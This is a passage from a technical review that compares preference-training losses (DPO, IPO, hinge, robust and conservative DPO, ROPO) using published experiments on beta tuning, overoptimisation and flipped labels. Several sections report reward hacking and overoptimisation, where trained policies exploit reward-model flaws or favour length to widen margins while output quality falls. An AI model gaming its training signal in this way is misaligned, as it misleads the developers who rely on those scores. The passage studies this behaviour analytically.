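At large β, the policy stayed closest to its starting point with the squared loss and the truncated quadratic, and moved furthest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. The hinge was in between. At small β, all six losses led to similar divergences. The algebra suggests that this is because every loss is nearly linear over small margins. With β = 0.01, even a log-ratio gap of 20 gives a margin of only 0.2. IPO's target is then a gap of 100, which is too far away to restrain the policy. IPO's stronger regularisation therefore helps least at small β, where the policy is most likely to drift.

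A second experiment used the original human labels. Tang and colleagues compared the trained models with the supervised model they started from. A prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, enough to reduce the standard error to about 1 point. Almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and win rates dropped quickly at larger values. Peak win rates were again similar across losses. When the losses were compared directly with one another at β = 0.1, the results were close to even.

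This second result is better evidence for ordinary preference training, because the labels came from people rather than from the judge. It also shows that a good β transfers poorly, since the best range fell by about a factor of ten between two experiments on the same summarisation task.

### Decline within a single pass

In the GPO experiment, the later decline could have come from training on the same labels repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) avoids that possibility, because its models saw each pair only once. Overoptimisation means that training keeps improving its own objective while the quality of the output falls.

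The experiment covered DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge loss on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each combination of loss and model ran at seven values of β, for 63 runs. All the models had supervised training on the summarisation data, then one epoch of preference training on 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared their summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones, in random order.

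With all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference policy in KL divergence, then fell beyond some point. With weak regularisation, the models did best after about a quarter of the epoch and then got worse. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 steps, or 23,000 pairs. The learning rate was warming up for the first 150 steps, so the decline began only about 30 steps after warm-up ended.

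Shared weights are a better explanation for this decline than memorised labels, which can't be the cause because no pair had come up twice. When preferred responses tend to share a feature, such as length, favouring that feature can widen the margins on many pairs at once, and training can take this too far. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response explained more of its log-ratio in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the decline.

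One advantage of IPO over the other two losses was that it generally ended at a lower KL divergence at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation. This agrees with Azar and colleagues' argument that a squared loss enforces the KL penalty more effectively. But near the reference policy, the squared loss that Rafailov and colleagues used, (z − 1)², regularises twice as strongly as DPO's logistic loss at the same β, so a larger β for DPO would probably remove some of the difference.

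All three losses were run with the same seven values of β, which is better than using a single value but not the same as tuning each loss over its own range. If IPO's runs ended at lower divergences, they may never have reached the region where quality declines. Tang and colleagues swept β more widely and found that quality declined with IPO's squared loss as it did with the others. Together, the two studies suggest that IPO makes it harder to move too far from the reference by accident, but not that it gives a better model at a given distance from it.

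All the runs also used the same learning rate, but this matters less because their optimiser, RMSProp, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. That mostly cancels any constant factor between two losses, such as the squared loss's fourfold steeper slope at the start of training.

More surprisingly, the normalised hinge loss performed much like DPO. Like IPO, it does not reward widening a gap beyond 1/β, so a stopping point alone does not seem to provide IPO's advantage. Unlike the squared loss, the hinge separates near-ties as widely as obvious pairs and never narrows a gap that has passed the target, and either difference could matter. A smaller test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same rise and fall for DPO and the hinge, but did not include IPO.

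To summarise the humps, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and constants a and b,

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d).

The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a single peak and the use of d as the scale, but they don't establish this exact formula.

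Neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, predicted the policy's win rate, so neither helps decide when to stop training. With IPO, ranking accuracy and win rate appeared to have a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. A developer who tunes β by ranking accuracy may therefore choose a worse model, whichever loss function they use.

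The other measurement is the probability of preferred responses, which falls during training. The reference policy had supervised training on similar text, so preferred responses look roughly like samples from it. The average of log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the reference and negative elsewhere. Win rates rose at first as this average fell, and dropped only once it had fallen far, so some loss of probability isn't a failure in itself.

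Rafailov and colleagues traced where the probability goes in a toy model small enough to list every possible sequence. They gave a small recurrent network supervised training on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. IPO's fixed target did not prevent this shift, which is consistent with the earlier algebra. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results.

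### The hinge against PPO, and against its own variants

SLiC was first used on human preferences to avoid proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most early RLHF systems. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare summaries from their 770-million-parameter model with those from an earlier PPO model with 6 billion parameters. They used an 11-billion-parameter model to label the training pairs for their own model.

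| System from *SLiC-HF* | Opponent | Win rate | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | Supervised 6-billion model | 56% | 23.7 against 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF, labels from a pairwise ranking model | PPO model | 66% | 36.9 against 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF, labels from a single-response reward model | PPO model | 56% | 38.4 against 33.0 |

Only the 66% is statistically significant. The 56% in the last row equals the lead the supervised model already had before preference training. Both SLiC-HF models wrote longer summaries than the PPO model, and at equal length their quality was similar. Zhao and colleagues used the PPO model's published outputs and did not retrain it, so the architecture, the size of the labelling model and the tuning all differ along with the training method. The experiment supports their claim that SLiC-HF is a competitive and simpler alternative, but it does not show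 that a hinge loss is better than PPO.

The same paper shows how much the rejected responses contribute. According to the ranking model, the supervised model's summaries beat the human-written ones 45% of the time. Further supervised training on only the preferred responses raised this to 52%. Training with the hinge loss on both responses in each human-labelled pair gave 83%, and using pairs sampled from the model itself gave 86%. The ranking model also helped to train the 86% system, so that figure probably overstates its quality. However, in a separate test on 100 posts, human raters choosing among four summaries picked the one from SLiC-HF 73% of the time.

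When the model was trained directly on the human pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to use the ranking model to choose a checkpoint. They suspect the summaries grew because other models had written the responses in those pairs.

Liu and colleagues compared the losses more closely by training the same 770-million-parameter model on the same pairs with the logistic, normalised hinge and raw hinge losses. They used three sources of pairs: the human-labelled data, samples from the supervised model, and samples from their rejection method, RSO. The table gives percentage win rates against the human-preferred or human-written text for the human-labelled and RSO pairs. The "gold" judge is a reward model trained on the human preferences, and the other judge is PaLM 2-L, a general language model prompted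 with a few examples.

| Task and loss | Human pairs, gold judge | Human pairs, PaLM 2-L | RSO pairs, gold judge | RSO pairs, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic | 76.1 | 67.7 | 82.2 | 71.9 |
| Summaries, normalised hinge | 76.4 | 66.6 | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Summaries, raw hinge | 79.8 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 69.3 |
| Dialogue, logistic | 36.1 | 24.0 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 37.2 | 22.9 | 57.8 | 38.6 |
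| Dialogue, raw hinge | 27.6 | 15.7 | 55.2 | 32.6 |

The logistic and normalised hinge losses perform similarly. Across the three sources of pairs and two tasks, the logistic loss scores higher in all six comparisons when PaLM 2-L is the judge, by between 0.6 and 3.6 points. Under the gold judge, each loss scores higher in three. For dialogue, the source of the pairs matters far more than the choice between these two losses. Replacing the human pairs with RSO pairs raises the logistic loss's PaLM 2-L score by 17 points.

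On summaries, the raw hinge scores highest with the gold judge but lowest with PaLM 2-L, for every source of pairs. Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in a reward model. Their gold judge was trained on the same human data as the model that labelled the pairs, so the two may well share those flaws. On dialogue, the raw hinge ranks last with both judges.

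The raw hinge's poor scores are weak evidence against SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues ran it. Liu and colleagues set γ = 0.05 for every loss unless they stated otherwise, and varied γ only on the summarisation data. For the raw hinge, that value means a margin of δ = 1/γ = 20, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a margin of 1. With a margin of 20, the loss reaches zero only when the policy makes the preferred response about 485 million times as likely as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues also left out the supervised term. The poor scores could come from the missing reference policy, the large margin, the missing supervised term or a combination of them.

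Liu and colleagues also collected human ratings, but each rating task compared the three sources of pairs under one loss, so raters never saw outputs from the two losses side by side. On dialogue, average quality ratings were 0.23 to 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale for the normalised hinge than for the logistic loss. More generous raters in the hinge tasks would produce the same pattern, and Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion about which loss is better.

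### DPO and IPO from three starting points

None of the RSO experiments included IPO. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared IPO with DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from three starting points: the pre-trained model, the same model after supervised training on chat data, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Preference training used 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses. The table shows scores from MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, and percentage accuracy on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

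| Starting model and loss | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, DPO | 4.92 | 36.0 | 51.2 | 63.1 |
| Pre-trained, IPO | 3.11 | 19.9 | 52.3 | 62.4 |
| After supervised training, DPO | 6.75 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 59.9 |
| After supervised training, IPO | 6.18 | 31.3 | 41.4 | 59.9 |
| Instruction-tuned, DPO | 7.51 | 33.6 | 68.2 | 61.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, IPO | 7.60 | 38.1 | 67.0 | 60.7 |

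Whether IPO or DPO scores higher depends on the starting model and the test. IPO is far behind DPO in chat and mathematics on the pre-trained model, but leads in both on the instruction-tuned model. Its MT-Bench lead there is only 0.09 and comes entirely from the first turn of each conversation, where it scores 7.88 against 7.61. DPO leads on the second turn, 7.42 to 7.32. The paper says that Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, scored highest here, but its results table gives KTO 7.51, below IPO.

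The two methods' weak results without supervised training fit the theory. Both losses depend only on how the ratio of the two responses' probabilities changes, and neither directly rewards the model for writing the preferred response. If the reference policy can't yet hold a conversation, raising that ratio may not teach the model to. KTO raises the probability of good responses individually and still scored 6.10 from the same starting point. Contrastive Preference Optimization (unrelated to the constrained method with the same initials in the section on overfitting) scored 6.06. It adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred response, as SLiC-HF does with its own target text.

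Saeidi and colleagues also varied the amount of data for the model that had been through supervised training. All the methods reached their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. They suggest that supervised training had already produced most of the improvement. The result resembles the early peak in the overoptimisation study, and would mean that anyone comparing losses after training on all 63,000 pairs is comparing them after each has passed its best point.

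The comparison's main weakness is its tuning. Saeidi and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method and write IPO's target as 1/(2τ). If their τ is this β, IPO's regularisation near the reference policy equals that of DPO with β = 0.4, four times the strength used in the DPO runs. For any starting model, a difference between the IPO and DPO rows therefore reflects both the loss and the strength of regularisation. The difference could even reverse if each method used its best β.

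*Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes a design that avoids this problem by running DPO, IPO and KTO in several hyperparameter configurations each. It uses the Zephyr model with UltraFeedback data and the OpenHermes 2.5 model with OpenOrca data. Such a sweep can compare each loss at its best setting, and it shows how much a poor setting reduces performance.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

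IPO has another ambiguity, which can change its regularisation far more than a factor of four. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The derivation of IPO uses these sums, so the target gap of 1/(2τ) applies to the whole response. A program can also divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before taking the difference. If both responses have n tokens, the loss becomes

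(h/n − 1/(2τ))² = (1/n²) · (h − n/(2τ))².

The target for the total gap is now n times as large, as if τ had been divided by n. With τ = 0.1, the two versions ask for very different policies:

| Tokens in each response | Summed: total gap | Summed: gap per token | Averaged: total gap | Averaged: gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 100 | 5 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 5,000 | 5 |

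When log-probabilities are summed over tokens, a long pair reaches its target after a tiny change at each token. At 200 tokens, a 2.5% change in the odds per token is enough. Training on other pairs can easily push the gap past the target of 5, and the squared loss then pulls it back. Long responses therefore stay much closer to the reference policy per token than short ones.

With averages, every pair has the same target per token, whatever its length. At τ = 0.1, that target would require the odds to change by a factor of exp(5) ≈ 148 at every token, which ordinary training will not approach. The loss therefore stays nearly linear throughout training, and only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. To restore a total target of 5 for 200-token responses, a developer would need τ = 20.

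In DPO, averaging replaces β with β/n, which makes the gradient fade more slowly, but DPO has no finite target for a single label that averaging could move. Confusing summing with averaging is therefore a more serious mistake in IPO, where the regularisation comes from the position of the target.

When the two responses differ in length, the summed and averaged log-probability gaps can have opposite signs. Suppose the log-probability of a 100-token preferred response has risen by 10, and that of a 400-token rejected response has risen by 20. The summed gap is 10 − 20 = −10, so by that measure the policy has moved towards the rejected response. The averaged gap is 10/100 − 20/400 = +0.05, so by that measure it has moved towards the preferred one.

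IPO's theory still holds when log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, but for a different policy, one that gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The normalizing constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses, and the averaged loss is exactly the IPO loss for this new policy and a reference policy transformed in the same way. The guarantee therefore applies to the new policy rather than to the original model, which generates the responses users receive.

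This ambiguity affects the comparison by Saeidi and colleagues. They trained with TRL but do not state the version or whether their IPO loss summed or averaged log-probabilities over tokens. If it summed them, IPO was regularised four times as strongly as DPO near the reference. If it averaged them over responses of about 200 tokens, IPO was regularised about fifty times more weakly than DPO. IPO's score of 3.11 on the pre-trained model could therefore come from a policy that barely moved from the reference or from one that moved too far.

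### What developers use

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that developers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Two open models from that period, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then made it popular, and many variants followed in 2024. Any comparison that uses default settings therefore gives DPO an advantage, because those defaults come from experience with its logistic loss.

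More recent guides for developers still centre on DPO. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) presents it alongside supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning as one of three ways to adapt the company's models. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of its training service, gives the logistic loss with a fixed reference policy. The guide to Ludwig, a machine learning library, bases the choice between DPO and KTO on the type of feedback available rather than the shape of the loss, calling DPO "a natural first choice" for paired data and recommending KTO when users rate single responses.

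Researchers have also turned their attention to reinforcement learning. Hugging Face now documents settings for reproducing newer reinforcement learning methods in TRL. Its recipe for one of them, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, sets the coefficient of the KL penalty to zero. This removes the penalty that Azar and colleagues designed IPO to enforce, so the recipe relies on other limits to keep training stable.

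DPO's continued use is consistent with the experiments, since a developer who already has good settings for the logistic loss gains little by switching to one that performs about as well. But the evidence that the losses perform similarly comes from a narrow range of models. The newest model in the comparisons above is Gemma 2, from 2024, and the largest on which researchers compared more than one of these losses has about 7 billion parameters. The β sweep by Tang and colleagues, which covers all six losses, used T5 models with fewer than a billion parameters.

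## Experiments with noisy labels

Nobody knows which labels in an ordinary preference dataset are wrong, so training on the data as collected can't show what effect the errors have. Researchers therefore reverse a known share of the labels at random. If a share ε₀ of the labels is already wrong and a researcher reverses a share ε, the total error rate becomes ε₀ + ε − 2ε₀ε, because some of the flips correct existing errors. A dataset that starts with 15% errors has 29% after 20% of its labels are flipped, or 43% after 40% are flipped.

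Im and Li compared DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge loss in this way, as did Chowdhury and colleagues. Liang and colleagues left out the hinge loss but tested IPO on longer texts and more datasets. All three papers used models that are now old, from GPT-2-large to the Llama 3 family of 2024.

### Short answers at eleven flip rates

Im and Li trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two behaviours from Anthropic's persona datasets: a desire to remove safety precautions, and a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that can't communicate). The prompts contain statements, and the responses are at most six tokens long. They chose this data over HH because its original labels are cleaner. For each loss, they raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points and trained for two epochs on 90% of the data. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs with a positive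 margin, averaged over 10 runs.

The paper reports the accuracies as curves and describes the same pattern for all three losses, without ranking them. The acausal-trade statements form two classes that lie far apart in the model's embeddings, and accuracy on them stays high until the flip rate is large. The classes for the other behaviour are closer together, and accuracy starts to decline almost linearly at a low flip rate.

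A simplified calculation produces the same shapes. Suppose the embeddings have 512 dimensions and each class is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let the classifier be the first gradient step, which is the average embedding weighted by the recorded labels. Its expected accuracy depends on the distance between the class means and on the number of training pairs:

| Flip rate | Means 4 apart, 2,000 pairs | Means 4 apart, 200 pairs | Means 2 apart, 2,000 pairs |
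|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| 30% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| 40% | 89% | 68% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first step has the same direction under DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, so the table applies equally to all three. With well-separated classes and plenty of data, the first 20 points of noise have almost no effect, while the last 10 cause a 39-point drop.

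Im and Li also simulated this kind of data directly, using 512-dimensional points on a sphere and a linear model. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, accuracy fell less when the classes were tighter or there were more pairs. The same trends appeared with near-tie noise, for which they used a linear classifier's scores as the true reward. To reach an average error rate of 20%, they needed a temperature of 3.7 for the safety statements and 20.3 for the acausal-trade statements, so very few of the latter were near ties.

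The choice of model made a visible difference. The table gives the distance between the mean embeddings of the two classes for three models.

| Model | Safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model resisted flipped labels best on both behaviours, and the 3-billion-parameter model resisted them worst. Models with larger distances were more robust, but beyond a certain distance, further separation helped little.

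This experiment is the most reliable comparison of IPO, the hinge loss and DPO under noise, because Im and Li had no loss of their own to promote, started from relatively clean labels, and repeated every run. They found that all three losses tolerate random label flips when the classes are well separated, and that the data and the model matter a great deal. Their results don't support the idea that IPO resists flips better than DPO.

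The test could easily have missed a difference, though. The paper lists a single β of 0.1 and writes IPO's loss as (z − 1/2)², so the target gap is 5 for IPO, 10 for the hinge, and unlimited for DPO. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so it doesn't show how far each loss moved the policy. Training was also short. With batches of 100, a behaviour with 1,000 statements would give only 18 updates in two epochs, which may be too few for the losses to diverge or for the model to memorise its labels.

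### Film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed

Chowdhury and colleagues evaluated generated text. They gave GPT-2-large the first 20 tokens of film reviews from the IMDb website and trained it to continue them with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The model wrote four continuations per prompt, which make six pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. This left 10,000 correctly labelled training pairs, and they reversed the labels on 40% of them. They then trained with each loss for 1,000 steps at a batch size of 16, or 1.6 passes through the data.

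The scores in the table below are mean rewards. The second column gives the calculated margin that minimises each average loss for a pair whose true preference is certain but whose label is flipped 40% of the time. The calculation assumes that conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) used the true flip rate.

| Loss | Best margin | 200 steps | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
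| rDPO | Infinite | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DPO, clean labels | Infinite | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The scores follow the order of the best margins, except for DPO's dip at 400 steps and a difference of 0.01 between IPO and cDPO at the end. A loss with a larger best margin moves the policy further from its starting point, and in this task moving further towards positive sentiment always raises the score. The classifier doesn't penalise a policy for leaving the reference. The ranking may therefore reflect the strength of regularisation more than resistance to noise.

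If all the losses had the same β, lowering IPO's β would remedy its disadvantage. Under 40% flips, the best log-ratio gap is 0.10/β for IPO and 0.41/β for DPO, so IPO would need a β about a quarter as large to get the same gap. Robust IPO would have been a fairer comparison for robust DPO, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not test it.

The standard deviations reported beside the means, such as 0.88 ± 0.32 for DPO, describe variation between individual reviews, not between training runs. A score that is 1 in 88% of cases and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.32, and most of the other entries for noisy labels follow the same pattern. The means are therefore close to the share of reviews that came out positive. DPO's score fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.88, which suggests that scores vary more between checkpoints than between most of the losses. Robust DPO's lead is steadier,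 since it scored 0.99 at every checkpoint, as DPO did on clean labels.

The correction also worked for RLHF. Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on the flipped labels and then ran PPO for one epoch. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the robust correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. PPO scored lower than DPO on the same noisy pairs, which does not support Azar and colleagues' suggestion that a separate reward model protects RLHF from overfitting.

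Their second experiment used Anthropic's HH data without adding any label flips. They trained robust DPO with assumed flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained models with DPO and cDPO, using the same 10% rate for cDPO. The table gives each method's percentage improvement in win rate over the supervised model, where win rate is measured against the dataset's preferred responses.

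| Loss | GPT-2-large, judged by Llama-2-13b-chat | Llama-2-7b, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO | 24.32 | 51.20 |

The methods again rank in the same order as their margins, with cDPO the most restrained and rDPO the least. Only rDPO's flip rate was tuned, using held-out pairs that contain the same kinds of error as the training data.

Such pairs can still help choose between settings if the errors are random, because uniform flips shrink the differences in accuracy without changing the ranking. At a flip rate of 40%, settings that truly differ by 5 points appear to differ by 1, and telling them apart takes about 25 times as many held-out pairs.

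### IPO and DPO on chat and summaries

Liang and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, rDPO and cDPO with their own method, ROPO, on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained on two chat datasets labelled using GPT-4's scores (UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison) and on the human-labelled TL;DR summaries. In each dataset, they reversed 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 chat prompts, and with the dataset's preferred summaries on 500 Reddit posts. Each cell gives the percentage win rates with 0, 20 and 40% of labels reversed, counting ties as half a win.

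| Model and data | DPO | IPO | rDPO | cDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 88.5 / 87.3 / 82.9 | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 / 68.3 / 65.8 | 68.7 / 64.6 / 61.7 | 68.5 / 67.8 / 66.3 | 65.1 / 61.6 / 62.1 | 75.4 / 76.3 / 74.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 45.2 | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 | 59.4 / 56.6 / 49.4 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 |
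| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 59.8 / 55.4 / 50.1 | 57.8 / 57.0 / 55.9 | 54.0 / 55.4 / 54.2 | 68.9 / 69.4 / 66.7 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 51.1 / 46.1 / 44.7 | 51.8 / 50.6 / 49.6 | 49.8 / 50.2 / 49.9 | 52.2 / 50.8 / 48.2 | 55.9 / 54.4 / 54.5 |
| Llama 2, TL;DR | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 | 54.2 / 50.8 / 51.6 | 54.8 / 49.0 / 46.0 | 52.2 / 47.4 / 43.0 | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 |

Averaged over the six rows, flipping 40% of the labels lowers DPO's win rate from 65.3% to 55.3% and IPO's from 64.2% to 56.8%. IPO's lead at 40% comes entirely from Llama 2 on TL;DR, where it is 16 points ahead. Over the other five rows, DPO leads by an average of 1.5 points. The limited number of prompts alone means that the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points on chat and 3 points on summaries. Given that error, the TL;DR result for Llama 2 is the only clear difference between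 IPO and DPO at either level of added noise.

Liang and colleagues report that flipping 20% of the preference labels lowers DPO's score by up to 14.4 points and IPO's by no more than 5.0. At 40%, the results are less favourable to IPO. Its largest drop is 16.8 points, for Mistral on TL;DR, where DPO drops 13.4.

DPO's starting value of 90.6% for Mistral on UltraFeedback is not comparable with the other starting values because it is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers trained. The fall to 86.2% therefore partly reflects a different training run.

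#### Tuning

Liang and colleagues chose the best β on data without added flips (0.1 for chat, 0.5 for summaries) and kept it at flip rates of 20% and 40%. As in the comparison by Saeidi and colleagues, this made IPO's regularisation near the reference policy four times as strong as DPO's, if both used summed log-probabilities. The flips strengthened IPO's regularisation further. At a flip rate of 40%, its average target gap falls from 5 to 1 on chat and from 1 to 0.2 on summaries.

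A target of 0.2 for a whole summary requires the policy to change very little, which could explain why IPO looks so stable for Llama 2 on TL;DR. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps roughly its starting win rate, however many labels are wrong. By the same reasoning, Mistral's fall to 45.2% would be a return to the supervised model's level. Neither explanation can be confirmed from the table, which has no row for the supervised models. Lowering τ at the higher flip rates would have restored IPO's targets, but the search did not include that step.

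Liang and colleagues did make such an adjustment for robust and conservative DPO, searching the assumed flip rate separately for each dataset and noise level. This makes the table a useful independent test of robust DPO. Without added flips, robust DPO scores below DPO in all six rows. With 20% added flips, it scores higher in three rows, and with 40%, it scores higher in all six, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. This fits the theory. The lowest rate searched seems to have been 10%, which overcorrects data with few random flips, whereas the correction helps when flips are common. The smaller gains are uncertain, because picking the best of four settings at each noise level gave robust DPO an advantage over DPO.

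The cDPO scores deserve less trust. The cDPO formula printed in *ROPO* weights the recorded label by ε and its reverse by 1 − ε, which would train the policy against the labels when ε is below 1/2. This may be only a misprint, and cDPO often scores close to DPO, but its fall to 58.9% for Mistral on UltraFeedback does not fit the other scores in that row.

#### Repeated epochs

The clearest sign of damage from memorised labels comes from a second experiment on TL;DR, in which Liang and colleagues tested DPO after each epoch. Without added flips, Llama 2's win rate rose from 49.0% after the first epoch to 53.6% after the second. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after the first epoch to 39.2% after the third, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%.

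This is what the theory predicts for a loss that keeps widening the gap on flipped labels the model has memorised. It also supports early stopping, which the main table seems to reflect for DPO, since its 20% scores on TL;DR match those from the first epoch. Unfortunately, Liang and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for IPO, whose bounded target should help most when training makes several passes over flipped labels.

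#### A drop of 30 for every 10?

Papers often cite Gao and colleagues' 2024 study for how much label noise harms performance. Liang and colleagues give the usual version of the claim, that a 10% increase in the noise rate may lower DPO's win rate by 30%. The declines in Liang and colleagues' own table are much smaller. DPO's win rate falls most steeply for Llama 2 on TL;DR, dropping 14.4 points as the share of added label flips rises from 0 to 20%, or about 7 points for every 10 points of added flips. The average decline is 2.5 points for every 10.

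Both figures can be right, because added noise does more damage when the labels are already noisy. In the Gaussian calculation above, with distant means and 2,000 pairs, raising the flip rate from 40% to 50% lowers accuracy by 39 points, while raising it from 0 to 20% lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. The figure of 30 therefore describes how bad an increase in noise can be, and multiplying it by another dataset's flip rate would be a mistake.

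### Finding the flipped labels

The corrections so far treat every label alike. ROPO tries to identify the wrong ones. It gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss over both the weights and the policy. For a given policy, the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, so the method becomes a loop:

1. Train the policy with the mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses described in the previous sections.
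2. Drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.
3. For each dropped pair, sample three new responses from the model, and pair each with both of the original responses, which count as better. Keep the new pair with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat.

In the main table, ROPO has the highest win rate in every cell and loses at most 3.4 points when 40% of the labels are flipped. An ablation for Mistral on UltraFeedback shows how much each part contributes, as percentage win rates:

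| Version | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Mixed loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At 40% flips, replacing the logistic loss adds 3.7 points, filtering adds 1.7, and the new pairs subtract 0.4, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. The last two changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. With no added flips, the mixed loss lowers the score by 1.4 points, about what one would expect from ignoring labels to which the model assigns low probability.

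ROPO's lead on TL;DR is much larger, 16 points for Mistral even without added label flips. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the dataset contains a lot of noise. Another explanation is that ROPO trains on responses from the current model and the methods it was compared with don't. Liu and colleagues' experiments with the hinge and logistic losses showed that the source of the pairs can matter a lot.

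The new pairs also contain label errors, because ROPO always labels the dataset's response as better than the model's. GPT-4 prefers the finished model's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones almost four times out of five. By that measure, most of the new labels would be wrong late in training, unless choosing the pair with the lowest loss happens to select cases where the dataset's response is better.

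#### What the loss reveals about a label

Liang and colleagues examined the 20% of TL;DR pairs with the highest loss. About 60% of these pairs had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. If 20% of all labels had been flipped, removing these pairs would lower the flip rate to 10% with ROPO and 16.5% with DPO, but would also remove many correctly labeled pairs in both cases.

They explain the difference with two theorems about when a flipped pair has a higher loss than a correct one. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response in each pair, and 30% of the labels are flipped. DPO's predicted probability then has to be within 4 percentage points of its optimal value of 54%, whereas the sigmoid loss allows an error of 50 points from its optimal value of 100%. The sigmoid loss allows a larger error only because its optimal value is higher. Both conditions require a predicted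 probability above 50%, so the policy has to rank both pairs correctly.

The logistic, sigmoid and mixed losses all fall as the margin rises, so for a given policy they rank the pairs in exactly the same order. This is a more general reason to doubt that the loss value itself makes ROPO's filter work better. The filter can only work better because training with its loss produced a policy that had memorised fewer flipped labels.

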